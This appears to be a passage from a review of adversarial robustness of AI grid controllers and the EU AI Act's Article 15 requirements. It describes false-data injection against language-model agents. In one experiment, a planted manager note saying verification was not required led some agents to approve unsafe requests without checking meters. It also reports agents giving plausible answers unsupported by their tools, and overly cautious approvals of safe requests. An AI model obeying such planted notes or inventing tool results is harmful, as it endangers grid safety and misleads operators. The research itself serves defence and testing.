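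In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested both dangers on a simulated 123-bus distribution network with 26 solar installations. The network operator had limited the output of some installations, and their managers asked to raise it again. A request was safe if granting it kept every voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit. The attacker falsified the installations' telemetry to make the estimated voltages too low, and the false data usually passed the residual tests.

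An ordinary check, like the shields on transmission grids, simulates each request from the same estimate as the agent. It approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Xia's alternative also takes readings from customers' electricity meters over a separate channel. It approves a request only if, at each of four points,

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 1.05

Suppose the true voltage is 1.045, the falsified estimate is 1.035, and the request would raise the voltage by 0.010. The ordinary check predicts 1.045 and approves the request, while the second check predicts 1.055 and rejects it. With a small trial increase added, the second check approved only 3.1% of the unsafe requests. It also rejected 22% of the safe ones, though Xia had chosen safe requests that were all within 1% of the limit. Attacks designed against this check got 20% of unsafe requests through.

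Giving the same four meter readings to the state estimator worked less well than the direct comparison. With both methods set to the same target for false rejections, the estimator approved 32% of the unsafe requests, and the direct comparison approved 8%. The estimator has to reconcile the true readings with the false ones, and its estimates mostly followed the false ones.

Xia then let Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, all current models when tested in November 2026, decide on requests. The agents had the same estimate and grid model as the ordinary check, so Xia expected them to fail as it had. But they could also read the customers' meters, and they did so in 89–100% of episodes. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false telemetry caused a violation, while a simple script that relied on the estimate caused one every time.

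The agents benefited from being free to look further, but this depended on having independent meters and tools that labelled each piece of data with its source. The labels may have prompted the agents to compare sources. Their caution also led them to allow only 68–76% of the requested increase in safe cases without false data, compared with 96% when the script worked with Xia's check.

In another version, a note from the company that manages the installations said verification was not required. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. Three failures in 87 are too few to show that the note made a difference. Haiku's two failures do show how such a note could do harm, since the agent skipped the meter readings that had protected it in other cases. Xia's check, which runs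 outside the agent and doesn't depend on what the agent has read, would have stopped all three.

In a further experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could choose whether to call the check. Haiku called it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them, and making the check compulsory did not reduce violations. Almost all the remaining violations followed requests that the check had approved. Most occurred where the grid's records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase, one of the three conductors of the supply. The check uses those records to predict the voltage rise. Its separate meters therefore protect it from false telemetry, but not fully from errors in its own model.

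### Checking agents' claims against grid physics

An agent can also make a false statement about correct data, and other agents may then act on it. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) simulated three learned agents on a rural network. The first forecasts demand and renewable output, the second estimates voltages, and the third decides how to use batteries and how much renewable output to cut. The third is a language model with only 0.83 million parameters, which Bahi and Masrur trained from scratch for this task, so its errors may not resemble those of a commercial model.

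GridAnchor compares the agents' claims with one another, with the meters and with a linear model of the grid:

v ≈ v_ref + S_p·(p − p_ref) + S_q·(q − q_ref)

Here v is the voltages, p and q are the active and reactive power fed in at each bus, and "ref" marks a known operating point. The matrices S_p and S_q describe how strongly the voltages respond to changes in p and q. If the forecast implies a voltage of 1.04 at some bus, a meter there reads 1.04, and the second agent gives 1.01, that claim is probably wrong. A neural network trained on such residuals flags suspect claims. GridAnchor then replaces the flagged values and queries the third agent again. If the new answer still looks wrong, GridAnchor makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the predicted voltages within limits.

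Bahi and Masrur inserted eight kinds of error, including wrong units, reversed signs and outdated messages. They scored detection on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.04. GridAnchor scored 0.846 and the best of six simpler detectors 0.837, a difference well within the margin of error. A method that recomputes each agent's answer several times, and is given the size at which an error matters, scored 0.874.

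When the agents controlled the simulated network for 16 test days, GridAnchor kept every voltage within limits. Without protection, 0.07% of the voltages were outside the limits. Two simpler detectors with the same correction steps reduced this to 0.0002%, so the corrections may matter more than the choice of detector. A filter that adjusted every action without trying to detect errors also prevented all violations, but it cut 50 MWh of renewable output, compared with 33 MWh for GridAnchor.

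GridAnchor was weak against outdated messages (a score of 0.22) and slow drift (0.44). An outdated message is internally consistent, like the replayed readings that none of Blakely's detectors caught.

These tests corrupted the agents' claims but left the measurements accurate apart from ordinary noise and gaps. Removing another 20% of the meter readings hardly changed GridAnchor's score. But if an attacker lowered the meter reading in the example to 1.01, the reading would support the false claim and contradict the correct forecast. GridAnchor therefore complements an independent source of measurements but can't replace one.

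### Faulty tools and larger models

An agent's tools may also respond late, wrongly or not at all. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools that can delay, drop or alter responses or replace them with error messages. They based the mix of faults on problem reports from public software projects. The agents used two open-weight OpenAI models from August 2025, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The 25 tasks were general ones, such as converting units, and did not involve plant control.

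The experiment comprised 1,350 runs, a third of them with faults. The faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one (p = 0.96), but the confidence interval allows a modest advantage for either. Under faults, the larger model completed 91% of its runs and the smaller one 96%, a difference that could be due to chance. The software framework around the model may matter more than model size, but the evidence is also weak, partly because some frameworks called the tools more often and so encountered more faults.

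The mix of faults may have hidden an advantage of the larger model. About 71% of the faults were explicit error messages, and 91% were permanent. If the only tool with the necessary data has failed permanently, even a much better model can't recover the data. Only 19% of the faults were responses altered without warning, the kind closest to false telemetry.

In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no support from its tools, and some of these answers scored well. This happened almost as often without faults, in 21 runs. In a plant, an agent that guesses a missing tank level is more dangerous than one that stops and reports the failure, so tests should score them differently.

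*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now well out of date, on scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. The tests reworded the tasks and added timeouts, refused requests and incomplete responses. GPT-4o cost 82 times as much and was no more reliable overall. Price is only a rough guide to the models' sizes, which neither company has published.

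The Claude models that Xia tested are the only current models in these comparisons and the only ones tested on grid data. With no checking rules in the prompt and no external check, Haiku caused six violations in 110 unsafe requests, Sonnet two and Opus none. When the prompt spelled out the checking rules, Haiku caused one, Sonnet four and Opus three. The more expensive models did better only without the rules, and all the counts are small. These results give a plant owner no good reason to rely on a larger model to cope with bad data.

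## What the EU AI Act and technical standards ask for

Each research team in the earlier sections chose its own disturbances, limits and scores. Companies that sell AI for European grids, gas networks, heating systems or waterworks will have less freedom once the main duties of the EU AI Act take effect. Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act turns some of its ethical principles into binding requirements for these systems.

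### Article 15 clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of Article 15, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. It sets no numerical threshold. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't provide a test that developers can run today.

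Paragraph 3 of Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider, the company responsible for the system, has tested. Accuracy is hard to define for a controller because there is no list of right answers to compare its actions with. One provider might report the share of hours within voltage limits and another the money saved, and the two measures could rank the same controllers differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the accuracy and consistency requirements particularly problematic for AI agents. The water-tank study counted draining the tank as a success even when the water had not risen, so someone with a different definition of a correct action could have reported different results.

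Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. These include noise, stuck meters and lost packets, as well as network delays, because the network is part of a controller's environment. The system must be "as resilient as possible", which sounds stricter than "appropriate" but is no easier to measure. Backup and fail-safe plans are permitted solutions but are not required. If a system keeps learning in service, its developer must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a controller with a faulty meter might hold the voltage too low for months and then train on records in which low voltage looks normal.

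The paragraph doesn't use "resilient" to mean able to recover, since it has no measure of how quickly performance must return once the data is correct again. CORDIS also describes AI4REALNET's recovery metrics as a complement to the Act's concept of robustness.

Paragraph 5 requires a high-risk system to withstand attackers' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples, which the paragraph defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The calculated voltage readings in Chung and Zhang's study fit this definition well, but replay and matched false data fit it less well, because a controller that receives consistent false data showing a surge in demand and orders more generation has arguably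 made no mistake, given its input. The paragraph's general requirement to withstand attacks probably covers these cases, but only if the meters and their network count as part of the system.

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test a system before it goes on sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose. The provider chooses these itself but must define them before testing. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), most providers may also assess their own compliance if they keep extensive technical documentation.

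### Which infrastructure controllers are high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Commission published draft guidelines on the list in May 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the company using the system must also be one that its government has designated as a critical entity. The same controller can therefore be high-risk at a large network operator but not at a small one.

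The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

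This wording clearly leaves out a controller that reduces a household's electricity bill. It is less clear whether it leaves out agents that relieve congestion on a transmission grid. A provider can truthfully describe such an agent as an optimiser, because switching lines is cheaper than redispatch, and the amendment lets the provider determine the intended purpose. However, false readings can lead the agent to black out a city, which is a good argument for applying the exception.

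An older recital conflicts with the amended article. DATUREX's *Recital 55* reproduces text that describes safety components as directly protecting infrastructure but "not necessary" for it to function. A literal reading would count an extra overload alarm as a safety component, but not the controller that the grid relies on every five minutes. The amended article should prevail, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

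The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples:

| Supply | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | AI pressure sensor; prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | None given |
| Gas | None given | Prediction of pipeline maintenance needs |
| Heating | None given | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; outage warnings to operators; forecasts of grid imbalance |

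The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) give no example for these four sectors of a controller that acts by itself. The closest comparison is a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights, which the draft treats as high-risk. For advisory systems, small differences in use can change the classification. Anomaly detection on a grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but another example excludes it if an operator checks the anomalies to enrich a decision. The draft also excludes imbalance forecasts, while acknowledging that bad ones can affect grid stability. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

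The industry association Eurelectric argued for a narrow high-risk class in its *Response to the consultation on the classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), saying that a broad one would add compliance work without adding safety. Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, written before the amendment took effect, reports the opposite complaint, that the narrow definition may exempt systems for managing demand. Eurelectric's argument is convincing for a demand forecast whose errors a control room can absorb, but weaker for fleets of home batteries. The Act classifies each system by its purpose and user, but the danger from an attack on such a fleet depends on the total load that shifts at once.

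### Application dates and late standards

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For machinery, the Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028.

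Systems already on the market before the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Selling a single unit before the date is enough to exempt the model, so a provider that sells one controller in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without certification. Neither the amended article nor its recital specifies whether retraining a policy counts as a significant change. This matters for learned controllers because they may need retraining whenever the grid changes.

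The amendment's recitals give late standards as one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Using one is voluntary, but the law presumes that a provider who follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal meets the requirements it covers. Without a harmonised standard for Article 15, providers have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" means and justify their decision if an authority asks. A system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them, but its provider still has to demonstrate accuracy and robustness.

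### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 can say about a controller

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, which is already available, describes how to assess neural networks with formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a range instead of testing examples. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists the ISO/IEC 24029 series among documents relevant to Article 15, but following the series doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

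Three of its properties matter here. In the report's notation, with a true state s, a policy π and a set B(s) of permitted false observations, they amount to the following:

- *Stability:* π(o) = π(s) for every observation o in B(s), so the decision never changes.
- *Sensitivity:* how large the difference between π(o) and π(s) can become within B(s).
- *Reachability:* whether the controlled system can end up in a given set of states, such as a blackout, after a number of steps.

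If the measured frequency is off by up to 0.02 Hz, the effect on the 10 MW battery from the first section depends on the true frequency. At 50.00 Hz, the largest error changes the command by about 0.01 MW, which is harmless, but the battery still strictly fails the stability test. At 49.70 Hz, the same error changes the command by 0.63 MW. A sensitivity limit can distinguish the two cases, so it is better suited to controllers with continuous outputs, while the stability test suits controllers that choose from a list of switching actions.

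Neither property involves time. In the simple frequency loop with a gain of 0.5 per second, an error of 0.02 Hz changes the rate of correction by 0.01 Hz per second, whether the readings are prompt or four seconds old. The controller's sensitivity is therefore the same, but the four-second delay makes the loop unstable. Only a reachability test would find this failure. But to prove that a blackout is unreachable, the tester needs a model of the grid as well as the neural network. Formal methods usually enclose all possible outcomes in a set that is somewhat too large, and the excess tends to grow with every step, so a method that gives a useful proof for one decision may not give one for a day of 288 decisions.

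Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, note that the standard mainly applies to classification and regression and provides no performance metrics for its properties. They check stability by counting changed decisions and reachability by counting the steps before the grid fails. This adaptation is sensible, but it relies on simulated attacks, so a good result does not prove robustness. The reachability measure is more useful, because random errors in their test changed many decisions but did little harm.

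### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 15 for AI in infrastructure. CISA and its partner agencies have published principles, including a recommendation to keep a human in the loop, but these are advisory. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covers reliability, safety, security and resilience, is also advisory. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) explains that a robustness test has to specify the system, expected behaviour, disturbances, procedure and acceptance criteria. It finds that neither NIST's framework nor Article 15 provides such a specification by itself.

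The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, which become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. Among other things, they require grid operators to secure critical control systems, protect the real-time data that control centres exchange, and have a procedure for judging the quality of that data. These duties apply whether a person, a fixed formula or a learned policy makes the decisions. They make it harder to corrupt a controller's data but do not require a test of how the controller would respond to corrupted data. The standards also do not cover gas, water or most local electricity distribution networks.

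European grid operators have binding operating and security rules too. The main difference is that the EU also regulates the AI system as a product, so the company that supplies it has duties as well. An operator that trains its own controller may have both sets of duties, and Eurelectric asked the Commission to confirm this.

### One controller under the Act

Suppose a European transmission operator, designated as a critical entity, buys a learned controller that reroutes power every five minutes without human approval. The provider first sells it in 2028 and accepts that it is high-risk. The Act requires testing but names no test for such a controller. The table shows which tests the Act's provisions support and what the provider still has to decide.

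| Test | Basis in the Act | Left to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Accuracy, with declared metrics | Whether to count overloads, costs or blackouts |
| Noise, missing and stuck readings | Resilience to errors and faults | How many meters fail, how often and for how long |
| Late readings | Resilience to faults in the environment | The range of delays and the demand on the grid |
| Small calculated changes | Measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate | The size of the changes and the attacker's knowledge |
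| Replay and matched false data | Probably the general duty to withstand attacks | Whether to test this at all |
| Total loss of data | Resilience to faults; a fallback is optional | When the controller hands over, and to what |
| Recovery after an attack | No measure or time limit | Everything |

No row has a pass mark, and compliance checklists don't supply one. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes a yes-or-no check that the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which deals with hiring software, rightly includes a question about what numerical threshold corresponds to the appropriate level of robustness, but the provider has to supply the answer.

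Published studies set different limits on how much an input can be changed. Broda-Milian and colleagues used 3% of an input's range, Chen and colleagues used 5% of normalised values, and Chung and Zhang allowed 10% of the nominal voltage. Tjhay and colleagues also used 10% for their calculated changes, citing earlier work in which a state estimator could not detect anything smaller. Their limit is easier to defend because it is the only one of these that refers to what the grid's own checks would catch. A provider that preferred 3% could still cite Broda-Milian and colleagues as precedent.

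### Who should set the pass mark

Grid operators already have limits for voltage, frequency and line loading, which apply whatever software controls the grid. These limits form part of a pass mark for AI controllers, but the pass mark still needs to specify the disturbance under which a controller must stay within them and how often it may fail.

Fixed thresholds would let buyers compare controllers from different companies, and authorities could enforce a fixed number more easily than the word "appropriate". Thresholds would also stop a provider that assesses itself from choosing an easy test. This is a real risk, because even published research can use a score that means little. For example, the resilience index in Siddique and Zafar's snapshot depended only on packet loss and delay.

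The argument for letting each operator decide is that the same limit can suit one grid and not another. Lou and colleagues' test grid tolerated a delay of 6 seconds at low demand but only 2 seconds at high demand, so it would have met a requirement to tolerate 3 seconds only when demand was low. A battery that must respond within half a second could not meet that requirement, while almost any controller could meet it on a tank that takes hours to fill. Developers can also train controllers to pass a fixed test, much as Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller exploited the rule that governed its opponent.

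These arguments concern different parts of the test, so a regulator does not have to choose between them. It could specify which kinds of disturbance to include and how hard to search for the worst case, and require comparisons with performance on clean data and with a conventional controller. The operator could then use records of its own network to set the sizes of the errors and delays, and publish those sizes before the test. Operators know their networks better than any regulator, but they have an interest in approving a system they have already paid for, so someone independent should review their choices.

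The number of test runs should also be fixed. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails on fewer than 1% of days, a tester needs about 300 independent days without a failure. Chung and Zhang's best agent had no voltage violations under attack in 50 test days. Even if those days were independent, the result would be compatible with violations on almost 6% of days.
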